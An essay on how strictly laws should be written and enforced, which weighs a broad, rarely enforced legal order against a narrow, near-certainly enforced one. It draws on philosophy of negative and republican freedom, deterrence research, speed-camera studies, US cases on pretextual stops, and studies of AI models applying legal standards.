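Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that an earlier study had put to 61 American federal judges. A passenger injured in a car accident is owed $750,000 for pain and suffering if Nebraska law applies, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. In one version, a rule requires the judge to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other, a standard leaves the judge to work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and to use that state's law.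 GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

That standard was an easy one, since the experiment treated the state where both parties lived as the correct answer. Posner and Saran add that some judges may have been using the latitude a standard gives them, which the experiment would count as error. Criminal cases with more to weigh are a harder test. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments in 128 real cases with the courts' decisions. The answer from the best model, GPT-5.6, was closest to the court's judgment in 120 cases and, in seven of the other eight, to one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances. The other commercial models tested leaned the same way, though less strongly. Eight misses are too few to establish much, but they suggest that a capable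 model may treat a standard a little too much like a rule.

A machine can now enforce a law without an exact rule, but an exact rule is still useful to the person who has to obey it. A driver who learns only afterwards that a model classified 62 mph as unreasonable had no reliable way to avoid the fine.

### A speed limit for one driver

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed a way to give people that certainty in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). The legislature would set only a general goal, and a machine would translate it into microdirectives, each an exact instruction for one person in one situation. Their example is a limit of 51.2 mph for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The limit would change as soon as conditions did, without any change to the statute. The driver would get the certainty of a rule, and in theory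 the instruction would fit the law's purpose as closely as a well-applied standard.

In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat extend the idea well beyond roads, by analogy with personalised medicine. How much care people owe to others would depend on their abilities. Buyers' rights to return goods would depend on their needs. Criminal penalties would vary with the profit an offender hoped to make and how far the offender had reduced the chance of detection.

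Personalised laws could correct the mismatch that Schauer described. A careful driver at dawn might get a limit of 85 and a tired driver in fog a limit of 40, so the law could prohibit fewer harmless acts than a uniform limit does.

Günther nevertheless considers the perfect norm a false ideal, partly because the state must know a great deal about each person to compute the directives, and people have no control over what it collects or how it uses the data. They also don't know what directives others have received. If a driver with a limit of 51.2 cannot find out that a neighbour's is 58, the two have no shared law to complain about, and Günther expects solidarity between citizens to break down. Lawmaking would also move from parliament to the executive, because the executive deals with individual cases.

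The other objection would apply even if the process were open to everyone. In a democracy, the people who obey the law are also supposed to make it, and to be able to demand and give reasons for it. Günther fears that a system of microdirectives would treat people as streams of data to be managed, so that their views as citizens would no longer matter, and that their capacity for moral judgment might wither too. The objection depends on how much of the law works this way. Günther thinks it would be hard to object to a chip that slows a speeding car or a tool that helps a judge assess negligence.

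A government could partly answer the first objection by publishing its formula and an anonymised list of the results. People could then check whether similar drivers get similar limits. Publication would be less help to a voter who wanted to argue about the formula if it had thousands of inputs.

Exactness also does not limit how much the law covers. Someone who makes 1,000 trips of 20 minutes a year, and gets a new speed limit every minute, receives 20,000 directives a year. Each directive is as exact as a law can be, but a code made of them is not narrow. A speed limit governs only speed, but a machine that pursued the goal of safe traffic could also issue directives about which lane to use, how far to stay from the car in front, when to leave and whether to drive at all.

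### Testing the harm principle

If exact wording cannot keep a law narrow, a principle about what the law may prohibit might. The best-known such principle is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may compel adults only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good. A ban on murder passes this test, but a ban on adults using drugs at home fails it unless the use harms somebody else.

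Drunk driving is a harder case because most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. NHTSA's figures for impaired driving and for deaths come from different years and use different definitions, but together they suggest roughly one death for every 10,000 episodes of impaired driving. Mill accepted that a definite risk of damage can justify a law, so his harm principle allows the ban. But sober driving also carries some risk, and the principle does not determine how much is too much, so a legislature still has to choose a blood alcohol limit. Mill would also have let the law place tighter restrictions on a person already convicted of violence while drunk. That is closer to a judge ordering an offender to fit an ignition lock than to a law requiring one in every new car.

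Tax evasion is a harder case, because someone who hides £500 of income injures nobody in particular, and the loss is too small to have a noticeable effect on any hospital. Mill allowed the state to make people bear a fair share of the common defence and of other joint work that society needs. This permits a ban on tax evasion, but the ban's justification then depends on what the tax pays for, and an army is easier to justify than an opera house. A ban on evasion also depends on the whole tax code, since nobody can say what counts as evasion without knowing how much tax was due. A ban on theft depends on property law in the same way, so a list of 20 prohibitions could rest on thousands of pages of other law.

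With copyright, the test becomes circular. A person who copies a song leaves the owner's copy untouched and takes, at most, the price of a sale. A rival musician who writes a better song may take many more sales, but Mill held that losing in fair competition entitles nobody to protection. To say that the copier wrongs the owner and the rival doesn't, we have to assume that the owner already has a right to control copies, which is the right that copyright law creates.

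The harm principle is a standard for legislators that is clear in some cases and uncertain in many others. Legislators who applied it would remove many prohibitions from a broad law, but they would need more than the principle to draw up the short list that replaced them. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in 1999 that the principle no longer ruled out many prohibitions, because campaigners on every side had learned to describe what they opposed as harmful.

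### Staying just outside the law

When a law is a short list of exact prohibitions, people can avoid it by doing something almost identical that is not on the list. British law controlled drugs by naming them or their chemical families, so manufacturers of "legal highs" altered a molecule slightly and shops sold the result openly. Each time Parliament extended the list, manufacturers altered the molecule again. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead bans the supply of any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Open sale in shops largely ended, but the ban is so broad that it would cover coffee without an exemption. It is narrower in whom it binds, since possessing such a substance for personal use is an offence under the Act only in prison.

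Near-certain enforcement would make avoidance more attractive. A dealer in a prohibited drug may tolerate a 2% risk of a penalty on each sale. If the risk were 99%, a dealer who wanted to stay in business would have a strong reason to pay a chemist or a lawyer to find something the law does not cover.

A vague standard can deter people from exploiting gaps in precise laws, because nobody knows exactly where it is safe to stop. Since 2013, Britain's general anti-abuse rule has let the tax authority cancel the advantage from an arrangement that could not reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. Public opinion may favour that approach. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) found that people can hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law without breaking its letter. But a vague standard also deters people whose plans are lawful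 and who cannot afford an adviser to confirm it. Microdirectives would let the state close each gap as soon as somebody found it, but each fix would add another prohibition.

The danger for the narrow order depends on how it defines its 20 crimes. A poisoner can't escape the law of murder by inventing a new poison, because the law defines murder by the death and the killer's intention, not the method. Fraud is more of a problem, since swindlers keep devising new schemes. English law deals with that by making dishonesty part of the offence, and dishonesty is a standard. To catch new frauds, a narrow order would need something similar, and with 99% enforcement a person or a model would have to decide what was dishonest in almost every case.

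## Freedom as the range of acts left open

Narrowing a law permits more acts, while enforcing it more strictly prevents more of the acts it still forbids. To weigh these effects against each other, we need a sense of freedom that comes in amounts. Negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, is the natural candidate. Its best-known account, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), describes it as the area within which a person can act without obstruction from others. The wider the area, the freer the person. Only other people can shrink it, so being unable to jump ten feet in the air does not make someone unfree. Berlin added that a liberal-minded despot could leave subjects a large area of freedom. Whether the despot's unused power makes them unfree in some other sense is a separate dispute.

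The idea is much older than Berlin. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes used "liberty" in two senses. In one, liberty lies in "the Silence of the Law", and people may act as they please where the sovereign has made no rule. The narrow order has no rule against 380 acts that the broad order prohibits, so it is much freer in this sense, however strictly officials enforce the other 20 prohibitions. Hobbes's main sense was the absence of physical obstacles. A law that only threatens people is not a physical obstacle, and Hobbes accepted the consequence that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent." In this sense, neither order reduces anyone's freedom until officials lock somebody up or a device blocks an act.

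Jeremy Bentham defined liberty as the absence of coercion, so threats are central to his account. Michael Garnett argues in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (2022) that later writers have wrongly treated coercing people as much the same as preventing them from acting.

### Does a fine take the act away?

Most laws work by threatening a penalty, so their effect on negative freedom depends on whether an act is still open to someone who would be punished for it. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, thinks it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains his view with a mugger who says "Your money or your life!" The victim can still refuse. The threat makes refusing much less attractive, but Steiner does not want people's freedom to depend on what they find attractive. If it did, slaves could become freer by ceasing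 to want to leave. For Steiner, the victim loses freedom only when the mugger carries out the threat.

This oddly implies that a ban everyone obeys for fear of prison takes no freedom from anyone. Ian Carter, who studied under Steiner, and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer avoid this result by counting combinations of acts. In Garnett's example, a person may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both because they are far apart. A threat has a similar effect, since a mugger's victim can keep the wallet but cannot both keep it and walk away unhurt.

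In Carter and Costella (2021), *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview, Carter recalls standing with his father at the East German border when he was ten. His father told him that if he walked onto the grass and ignored the guard's shout, the guard would shoot. Carter could have walked onto the grass and ignored the shout, but he could not have done both and then gone home.

A speeding fine is a much milder threat of the same form. For the motorway with a limit of 80, the table compares a £100 fine that is always imposed for speeding with a device that stops the car from exceeding the limit.

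| Option | No enforcement | Certain £100 fine | Limiter set at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive at 85 | Open | Open | Closed |
| Keep the £100 | Open | Open | Open |
| Drive at 85 and keep the £100 | Open | Closed | Closed |

By Carter's and Kramer's measure, a small fine that is certain to be imposed takes away less freedom than preventing the act does. The gap narrows as the sanction grows, because ten years in prison rules out combining the crime with almost anything else. The gap also depends on how likely the sanction is. If only 2% of breaches bring a fine, a driver has a 98% chance of speeding and keeping the money. The measure accounts for this, since Carter and Kramer hold that people's freedom depends partly on how likely others would be to stop them if they tried.

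### Eight acts or nearly twenty

We can now compare the invented orders from the start of the report. If each prohibited act counts as blocked in proportion to the chance that the state responds to it, and all acts are equally important, the broad order blocks an expected 400 × 0.02 = 8 acts and the narrow order blocks 20 × 0.99 = 19.8. By this measure the broad order is much freer, although it prohibits twenty times as many acts.

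The result is sensitive to the broad order's enforcement probability of 2%. The two orders would be equally free at 4.95%, since 400 × 4.95% = 19.8. A broad order enforced against one breach in 50 would be freer than the narrow order, while one enforced against one in 20 would be very slightly less free. Few people know the real figure for their own country that precisely.

Counting a punished act as blocked overstates the effect of a fine, as the table of the driver's options shows. Correcting for this lowers the broad order's total more than the narrow order's, because the 20 gravest acts would normally lead to prison and many of the other 380 to a fine. If a fine counted as a tenth of a blocked act and prison as a whole one, and all the 380 carried fines, the broad order would block 1.16 acts and the narrow order would still block 19.8, which puts the narrow order further behind in freedom.

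### Acts that people give up out of fear

The calculation assumes that people in the broad order go on doing all 400 acts and are occasionally punished, but some will stop. Suppose that fear keeps them from 40 of the acts. Those 40 count in full and the other 360 count at 2%, so the broad order's loss is 40 + 7.2 = 47.2 acts, more than twice the narrow order's 19.8. Deterring just 13 acts would be enough to make the broad order's loss the larger one. Fear can add little to the narrow order's loss, which cannot rise above 20 acts even if everyone gives up everything it prohibits.

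A known risk of 2% can deter people because the official sanction is often the smaller part of what an offender loses. A drug conviction that brings a builder a fine may end a nurse's career or a foreign student's visa. The same broad order could therefore remove about 8 acts from the builder's options and closer to 47 from the nurse's, even if the police treat them the same way.

Philosophers dispute whether acts given up out of fear belong in the total. Kramer imagines that Bob abducts Kathy and puts her in a shed but forgets to lock the door, and Kathy never tries the handle. On Kramer's account, she is free to leave but does not use that freedom. A nurse who avoids a drug that 98% of users take without penalty seems in a similar position. Nothing stops the nurse in 98 cases out of 100, so on this account the broad order's total would stay at 8.

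In Garnett's counterexample, A implants a chip in B's heart that lets A kill B by pressing a button, and B obeys A's every whim. After five years the chip fails without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. During those later years nothing prevents B from defying A, so an account based only on prevention implies that B is fully liberated. Garnett finds that implausible, because B is as subject to A's will as before. He concludes that coercion reduces freedom even when it prevents nothing.

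An empty speed-camera housing is a minor case of the same thing, since drivers brake for it even though it never leads to a fine. If Garnett is right, the 47.2 adds together the penalties people would face and the acts they avoid under threat, so it no longer measures only prevention. Adding the two is still reasonable if the aim is to measure how much of their lives people give up because of the law.

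### Giving murder less weight than street trading

So far the freedom to kill someone has counted for as much as the freedom to sell fruit on a street corner. Suppose that each of the 380 lesser acts still counts as 1 and each of the 20 grave ones as 0.1. The broad order then reduces freedom by 7.64 and the narrow order by 1.98, even without assuming any fear. The ranking changes once a grave act counts for less than about 0.39 of a lesser one. Anyone who values one ordinary liberty more than the liberty to commit three grave crimes should therefore rank the narrow order first.

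Carter objects to this kind of weighting. If more valuable options make people freer, then saying how free people are only repeats our judgment of what their options are worth. Liberals usually treat freedom as valuable in itself, and to respect that view we have to measure how much freedom there is before asking what it is good for. Kramer takes a middle position, multiplying the physical extent of the available acts by factors that reflect their value. Carter replies that these factors make the measure depend on the value of particular acts again.

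John Locke seems to go further than Kramer, since he distinguished liberty from "licence". If the freedom to do wrong does not count, the narrow order takes no freedom from anyone. But a government could then declare all 400 acts wrong and claim that enforcing every prohibition left its people perfectly free. Carter argues more generally that a definition of freedom which already contains a theory of justice cannot help us judge between theories of justice.

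Giving grave crimes a low but nonzero weight avoids that problem and fits better with why people care about the comparison. Most people have plans that a ban on street trading or home brewing could upset, and few have plans that involve fraud. But the weight of the 380 acts needs the same scrutiny, because some may be trivial and others, such as dumping waste in a river, may do considerable harm without being among the gravest 20.

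### Can anyone count acts?

A sceptic may doubt that acts can be counted. A legislature could divide its ban on theft into separate bans on stealing items such as bicycles, phones and cars. If it did the same with every other crime, it could turn 20 prohibitions into 200 without forbidding anything new, and the narrow order's measured loss of freedom would rise from 19.8 to 198. The student programmers who automated a speed limit found breaches no easier to count.

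In 1979 the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor illustrated the objection by comparing Britain with communist Albania. Albania had abolished religion, but it probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than Britain. Londoners had to stop at lights every day, whereas many people practise their religion in public only once a week. A simple count of restricted acts might therefore show that Albania was the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that we cannot judge freedom without judging which acts are significant.

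Carter measures freedom by the physical extent of the action open to a person, so it does not matter how many names the law gives to an action. If a legislature splits theft into ten offences, the same movements are blocked and the total stays the same. In *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, Carter argues that critics who call this kind of freedom unmeasurable have misunderstood both measurement and the way acts divide into units. But whispering a forbidden opinion takes up much less space than parking a lorry, and hardly anyone thinks it matters less, so some weighting by value seems hard to avoid.

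Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls rejected the idea of measuring a total amount of liberty. They treat the claim that people should have as much liberty as possible as a claim about a list of particular liberties, chosen for other reasons. On that approach, the figures of 8 and 19.8 are irrelevant. The narrow order would do well if the 380 acts included public protest or worship, but would gain little if they were mostly parking offences.

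Another difficulty, raised by Steiner, is that a group's total freedom may never change. He treats freedom as control over physical things and places, so anything that one person cannot use is under someone else's control. When the police confiscate a car, the driver loses the freedom to use it and the police gain it. Carter, by contrast, thinks the total can rise or fall with property rules, scarcity and people's willingness to cooperate. Even if Steiner were right, it would still make sense to ask how the total is divided between ordinary people and officials.

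People can also compare these two orders without counting every possible human act. They can have a sensible opinion about whether to accept near-certain punishment for 20 acts in exchange for removing a 2% risk of punishment from the other 380.

### A small certain penalty or a large unlikely one

The comparison so far assumes that each act carries the same punishment in both orders. But a government that catches almost every offender may be able to punish each one less, which would reduce the burden the narrow order places on offenders. Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese jurist, argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a moderate punishment that is certain makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to escape. He held that the harm of the punishment only has to exceed what the offender gains from the crime, and he called anything beyond that tyrannical. He also argued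 that a person who already faces a cruel penalty may commit further crimes to avoid it.

Beccaria also wanted laws to be few and clear. He warned that forbidding many harmless acts creates new crimes instead of preventing any. He wanted punishment to be certain and mild too, so he came close to recommending a narrow law that is always enforced.

Consistent enforcement could allow much shorter sentences. If an assault brings five years in prison but only 2% of assaults lead to punishment, the expected sentence is 36.5 days. Under a narrow law enforced 99% of the time, a sentence of about 37 days would give the same expected punishment, and nobody would lose five years for an assault.

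The economist Gary Becker put the trade-off into a formula in 1968. The expected penalty is the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the sanction, so a $10,000 fine imposed on 1% of offenders has the same expected penalty as a $100 fine imposed on all of them. Becker later recalled that he began thinking about crime when he was late for a student's examination, weighed the cost of a car park against the chance of a ticket, and parked illegally on the street. His formula can support the opposite policy from Beccaria's, since raising a fine is much cheaper than catching more offenders.

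Two fines with the same average cost can feel very different. Most people are risk-averse, so they would rather lose a certain sum than take a gamble that costs the same on average. Under one standard assumption, that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, someone with $20,000 would find a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine as bad as a certain fine of $138. The equivalent is about $261 for someone with $11,000 and just over $100 for a millionaire. The unlikely fine is therefore harsher on the poor even before anyone pays it. Among 10,000 offenders, it takes $10,000 from each of 100 people, some of whom may lose their homes, while the certain fine takes $100 from everyone.

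If offenders were risk-averse too, heavy but unlikely penalties should deter them especially well. Research mostly suggests otherwise. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Becker took such findings to mean that offenders like risk. They may instead give little thought to distant punishments, or assume they won't be caught.

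In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested the Danish police. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes reports that robberies in Copenhagen had by then reached about ten a month, and that they soon rose to more than a hundred. Courts punished the robbers who were caught much more heavily than before, but that did not make up for the missing police. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, seem to have risen little. Wartime conditions were unusual, but they cannot easily explain why robberies increased when they did or why fraud rose so little.

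The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary tested the effect of severity by studying young offenders in Florida as they turned 18 and became liable to much longer sentences. Offending hardly fell at that age. Governments' attempts to make punishment more certain have had mixed results. From 2004, a Hawaiian programme called HOPE promptly jailed people on probation for a few days after every violation. In an early randomised trial, 21% of those in the programme were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. A later trial of the same approach at four sites on the American mainland found no overall difference in arrests.

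A mild but likely penalty seems to work on drivers. New York City's speed cameras lead to a $50 fine and no points on the licence, whereas a summons from a police officer typically costs several hundred dollars, according to SlashGear's *Do Traffic Cameras Actually Help Stop Speeders?* Drivers still mostly obey the cameras. This doesn't show what would happen at 99%, since no country has come near that figure for ordinary crime, but it suggests that a government with the narrow order's powers of detection would have little reason to keep a broad order's sentences.

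### Interference by other people

A law can also protect freedom, as the ban on robbery does. In Bentham's example, a neighbour has tied you to a tree, and the law can restore your liberty only by restricting the neighbour's. Berlin made the same point with the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". Locke went further and held that there is no freedom where there is no law, because freedom includes being free from "restraint and violence from others".

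In *Underenforcement* (2006), the American legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff examined places without that protection, where the police routinely leave serious crimes unsolved and respond slowly to calls for help. Many are poor neighbourhoods where the same police frequently make arrests for minor offences. Residents can face the disadvantages of a broad law without the protection that might justify it.

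The calculation for the two orders has so far left out the victims of crime. Suppose there are 2,000 ordinary lawful acts that a criminal might obstruct, such as walking home at night or leaving a bicycle outside a shop. Suppose also that crime obstructs each of these acts with a probability of 1% in the broad order, where 98% of robbers and thieves face no penalty, and 0.1% in the narrow order. That adds 20 blocked acts to the broad order's 8 and 2 to the narrow order's 19.8. The narrow order is now freer, with 21.8 blocked acts against 28, even though the count gives murder the same weight as street trading. With these 2,000 acts included, the narrow order is freer whenever its stricter enforcement cuts the chance of obstruction by more than 0.59 percentage points.

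These figures probably overstate the narrow order's advantage, because real police enforce some laws more often than others. American police solve more than half of the murders they record, but only about one in seven burglaries. A narrow order would therefore add a lot of protection against burglary and rather less against murder.

Berlin also warned against calling every benefit of a law a gain in freedom. People may be right to give up some liberty for equality or justice, but they have still lost liberty. Feeling safer is also not the same as being freer. But when one person kills another, the victim loses every option, so evidence about deaths matters to a measure of freedom as well as to public health. Some of the best evidence on automated enforcement comes from roads.

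### Do speed cameras save lives?

The largest American study, *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), by researchers at the University of Chicago, Columbia and Rutgers, compares how crashes changed where New York City installed cameras with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. This difference-in-differences design helps separate the effect of the cameras from citywide trends. The researchers found lasting reductions in crashes. A summary, *New study provides evidence about New York City's speed camera program*, gives the scale as 2,000 cameras, 700,000 collisions and 18 million tickets between 2014 and 2023. At $50 a ticket, speeding drivers paid about $900 million over those years.

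Crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure an effect on them more reliably. A 2017 study of British speed cameras by the economist Cheng Keat Tang provides more direct evidence on deaths. Tang estimated that within 500 metres of a camera, deaths fell by 58% to 68% and accidents by 17% to 39%. The size of the effect on deaths is somewhat uncertain, because very few people die near any one camera and authorities often chose sites that had just had a bad run of crashes. Tang also found signs that collisions increased beyond 1.5 kilometres from a camera, perhaps because drivers sped up again after passing it.

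The College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, which summarises earlier research, reports some evidence that fixed cameras have a greater effect than mobile ones on both crashes overall and fatal crashes. It reports no evidence that hidden cameras work better than visible ones. This matters for drivers' freedom because a driver who can see a camera knows when the risk of a fine is high and does not have to guess everywhere else.

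Cameras reduced speeding in Toronto school zones by 45%, as LePage (2025) reports in *Automated cameras cut speeding by 45 per cent in Toronto school zones*. Any fall in injuries to children is an inference from that result. Ontario's government still banned speed cameras across the province that November, after the premier called them a cash grab.

Even where speed cameras work, many people still die. Cameras made Philadelphia's Roosevelt Boulevard safer, but 19 people died on and around the sections with cameras in 2021 and 2022, just under 7% of all traffic deaths in the city, according to SSTI's *Speed cameras lower speeds and prevent crashes, new research confirms* (2024). The researchers expected the boulevard to remain the city's deadliest main road.

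*Ideal enforcement*, an essay with the same title as Smith and colleagues' article on traffic law, cites a suggestion that perfect compliance with existing traffic rules might reduce road deaths by just over half. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so if that is right, somewhat fewer than 20,000 would still die under perfect compliance. Preventing those deaths would require changing the rules or the roads. Speed cushions and narrower lanes slow nearly every driver without a prohibition or a fine. They also remove the option of driving fast, so a count of what the law forbids would miss this reduction in what drivers can do.

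## Freedom as security against arbitrary power

Measuring freedom by counting the acts open to a person treats a 2% chance of a fine the same whether it comes from a lottery among speeding drivers or from an officer who dislikes one driver's bumper sticker. Many people would feel less free under the officer, even if the odds were identical. Republican political philosophers, named for a tradition going back to Rome rather than a modern party, agree that they would be less free.

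Republicans hold that people are unfree when somebody dominates them, which means having uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, whether or not that power is used. Pettit, the philosopher most closely associated with this view, began developing it with the criminologist John Braithwaite in a 1990 work on criminal justice, and by 1997 he was calling it freedom as non-domination. The historian Quentin Skinner traced the idea to Roman law's distinction between free citizens and slaves.

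The standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave whose kind master may whip him at any time but never does. Republicans hold that this slave is no freer than a cruel master's slaves, and does not become freer by learning to keep the master in a good mood, because the master's power has not changed. Defining freedom as only the absence of interference implies the opposite in both cases. Republicans take the same view of a colony whose rulers mostly ignore it. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the people of England could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay "the last penny they have".

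Officials can have discretion without dominating anyone. A central bank chooses interest rates, but it does so for known purposes and has to answer for the results. The political theorist Frank Lovett counts power as controlled when effective, commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. Pettit goes further and requires the people subject to a power to control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can interfere with Andrea, but he doesn't dominate her, because he holds the key on her terms.

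### Hayek, Fuller and Raz on the rule of law

Legal philosophers reached a similar concern by asking what it means to be governed by law rather than by officials' wishes. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government should fix its rules in advance, so that people can foresee fairly well how it will use force. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that laws should be general, certain and equal for everyone. On this view, people who obey such a law are not obeying another person's will, because the lawmaker did not know whom it would affect.

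In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for law, the last of which is that officials act according to the published rules. Speed enforcement on Interstate 270 in Maryland does not meet this requirement, because the posted limit is 55 mph and the police let almost everyone drive faster. Joseph Raz argued in a 1977 essay that people can plan their lives only if the law can guide them. He applied this to enforcement, and thought prosecutors should not be free to ignore certain crimes or classes of offender.

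The narrow order does well by these standards because people can know in advance that an assault will bring a penalty and that selling fruit will not. In the broad order, the statutes are a poor guide to what will happen to anyone. But the broad-perfect order, with 400 prohibitions and 99% enforcement, does as well as the narrow one. Raz accepted such results and compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is a good quality whatever the knife is used to cut. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the standards AI should meet, similarly hold that one can measure how impersonally a state applies its rules without judging what the rules require.

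The rule of law is a reason to close the gap between the laws as written and the laws as enforced, but a government can close it either by repealing laws or by enforcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community whose known and properly controlled rules govern the smallest details of life. The community's members would be secure against arbitrary power but have hardly any choices left, so security cannot be all that matters about freedom.

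### The argument by premises

The republican case for the narrow order has four premises.

1. A broad law makes nearly everyone an offender.
2. When officials punish few offenders, somebody chooses which ones.
3. Little controls that choice.
4. People exposed to an uncontrolled choice are unfree, even if no official ever pursues them.

If all four are true, the broad law makes nearly everyone unfree, including the many who never pay a fine. Under the narrow law, there are few offenders and officials respond to almost every breach, so they have much less discretion.

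The premise that everyone is an offender is easiest to defend for traffic law. Robert Jackson, then US attorney general and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a police force enforcing traffic law strictly would arrest half of all drivers on any given morning. Little quotes the remark in *Selective and vindictive prosecution*. Jackson's figure is close to the 44% of British cars that exceeded the motorway limit in 2024. The evidence for other laws is weaker. The defence lawyer Harvey Silverglate titled his 2009 book *Three Felonies a Day*, but it describes individual prosecutions and does not count the felonies an ordinary American commits.

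A rough calculation shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of breaking each of the broad order's 380 lesser prohibitions, independently of the others. About 98% of people would then break at least one. If the chance for each of the 20 grave crimes is 0.1%, about 2% of people would commit at least one. The 98% is probably too high, since people who break one law tend to break others. The premise also requires the law to prohibit things that people ordinarily do, since a ban on 400 ways of handling plutonium would make few people criminals.

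It is less certain that somebody chooses which offenders to punish. A tax authority can audit returns at random, and a fixed camera photographs every speeding car at one spot but none elsewhere on the road. If the broad order's 2% were picked by lottery, nobody would have power over any particular person. Most policing can't work like that, because an officer who sees two speeding cars can follow only one and has to choose which.

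Sometimes a private person, rather than an official, chooses whom the law is enforced against. If the tax office acts mainly on tips, a landlord who knows that a tenant works off the books has power over that tenant. Republicans object to this kind of private power as much as to the state's.

Officials can also bind themselves. Guidance from British police chiefs suggests taking no action on a 70 mph motorway until a driver reaches 79, but it leaves officers free to act at lower speeds, so a driver at 75 still depends on their goodwill. If officers always waited until 79, that would be the real limit and the driver would not depend on them. On Lovett's account, such a reliable and well-known tolerance would be as good as a rule.

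### Whren, Armstrong and the choice of whom to pursue

American law is a good test of how far anything limits the police's choice of whom to stop. In 1993, plain-clothes vice officers in Washington, D.C., noticed a truck with temporary plates waiting at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. When they turned back towards it, the driver turned without signalling and sped off. The officers stopped the truck and saw bags of crack cocaine in the hands of a passenger, Michael Whren. Police department regulations allowed plain-clothes officers in unmarked cars to make traffic stops only when a violation immediately threatened somebody's safety. Whren argued that the traffic offence was a pretext for a drug search they had no grounds to make.

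The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Rushin and Edwards explain in *An Empirical Assessment of Pretextual Stops and Racial Profiling* that, under the ruling, an officer who identifies an objective traffic violation may stop the driver, even if the officer's real purpose is to pursue a hunch that would not justify a stop by itself.

In Whren v. United States, Whren's lawyers argued that traffic rules were so numerous and so hard to obey perfectly that police could stop nearly anyone they liked. The justices did not deny this, but said they knew of no principle for deciding when a code becomes so broad, and so often broken, that a violation no longer justifies enforcement. They added that a driver whom police singled out by race could rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

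Four weeks earlier, in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court had made equal protection very hard to rely on. Christopher Armstrong and others faced federal charges in Los Angeles for dealing crack. Their lawyers showed that the defendant was black in all 24 comparable drug cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991, and asked for the prosecutors' records. The Court refused the request, holding that a defendant must first produce credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similarly situated people of other races and did not. Little notes that critics call this a "Catch 22" because the evidence a defendant needs is often in the requested records.

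According to a 2009 article that Little cites, the last successful claim of racially selective prosecution appears to have been *Yick Wo* in 1886. San Francisco had banned laundries in wooden buildings unless the owner got permission from the city, which refused about 200 Chinese owners and approved nearly everyone else. The ordinance worked like a broad law on a small scale, since it prohibited the act for everyone and let officials choose the exceptions.

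Other controls on prosecutors are also weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prosecutorial Discretion* (2025) explains that once prosecutors have probable cause, they alone generally decide whether to charge someone and with what. The Justice Department has principles for making that decision, but they aren't binding. The limits that do exist mostly restrict bringing charges, so prosecutors have even more freedom not to charge someone.

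Washington State's supreme court banned pretextual stops in 1999 and relaxed the ban in 2012. Rushin and Edwards examined about 8.3 million stops by the state patrol and found that stops of non-white drivers rose relative to stops of white drivers after the change. The rise came mainly in daylight, when officers can more easily see who is driving. Asirvatham and Frakes (2022), in *Are Constitutional Rights Enough?*, studied over 7 million stops and tried to separate the ruling's effect from that of marijuana legalisation, which happened at about the same time. They found that the ruling had little or no effect. Courts enforce such a ban by excluding evidence from a later trial, which Asirvatham and Frakes suggest is too remote a prospect to influence an officer on the road.

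The disagreement matters for assessing bias, but both results support the premise that little controls officers' choice. Rushin and Edwards's result suggests that officers used the extra latitude as soon as they had it, while Asirvatham and Frakes's suggests that the strict rule had hardly been restraining them.

Some recent cases count against the premise. On 3 November 2026, federal prosecutors dropped all charges against Kseniia Petrova, a Russian-born Harvard scientist accused of smuggling frog embryos. A judge had found some evidence that the prosecution was vindictive and selective, and *The Justice Department’s Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (Schumer, 2026) reports that prosecutors gave up the case rather than disclose how they had decided to charge her. At least three other defendants in President Trump's second term have also produced such evidence. *Judges and Grand Juries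 Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) lists other cases in which judges or grand juries refused the administration subpoenas, search warrants or indictments.

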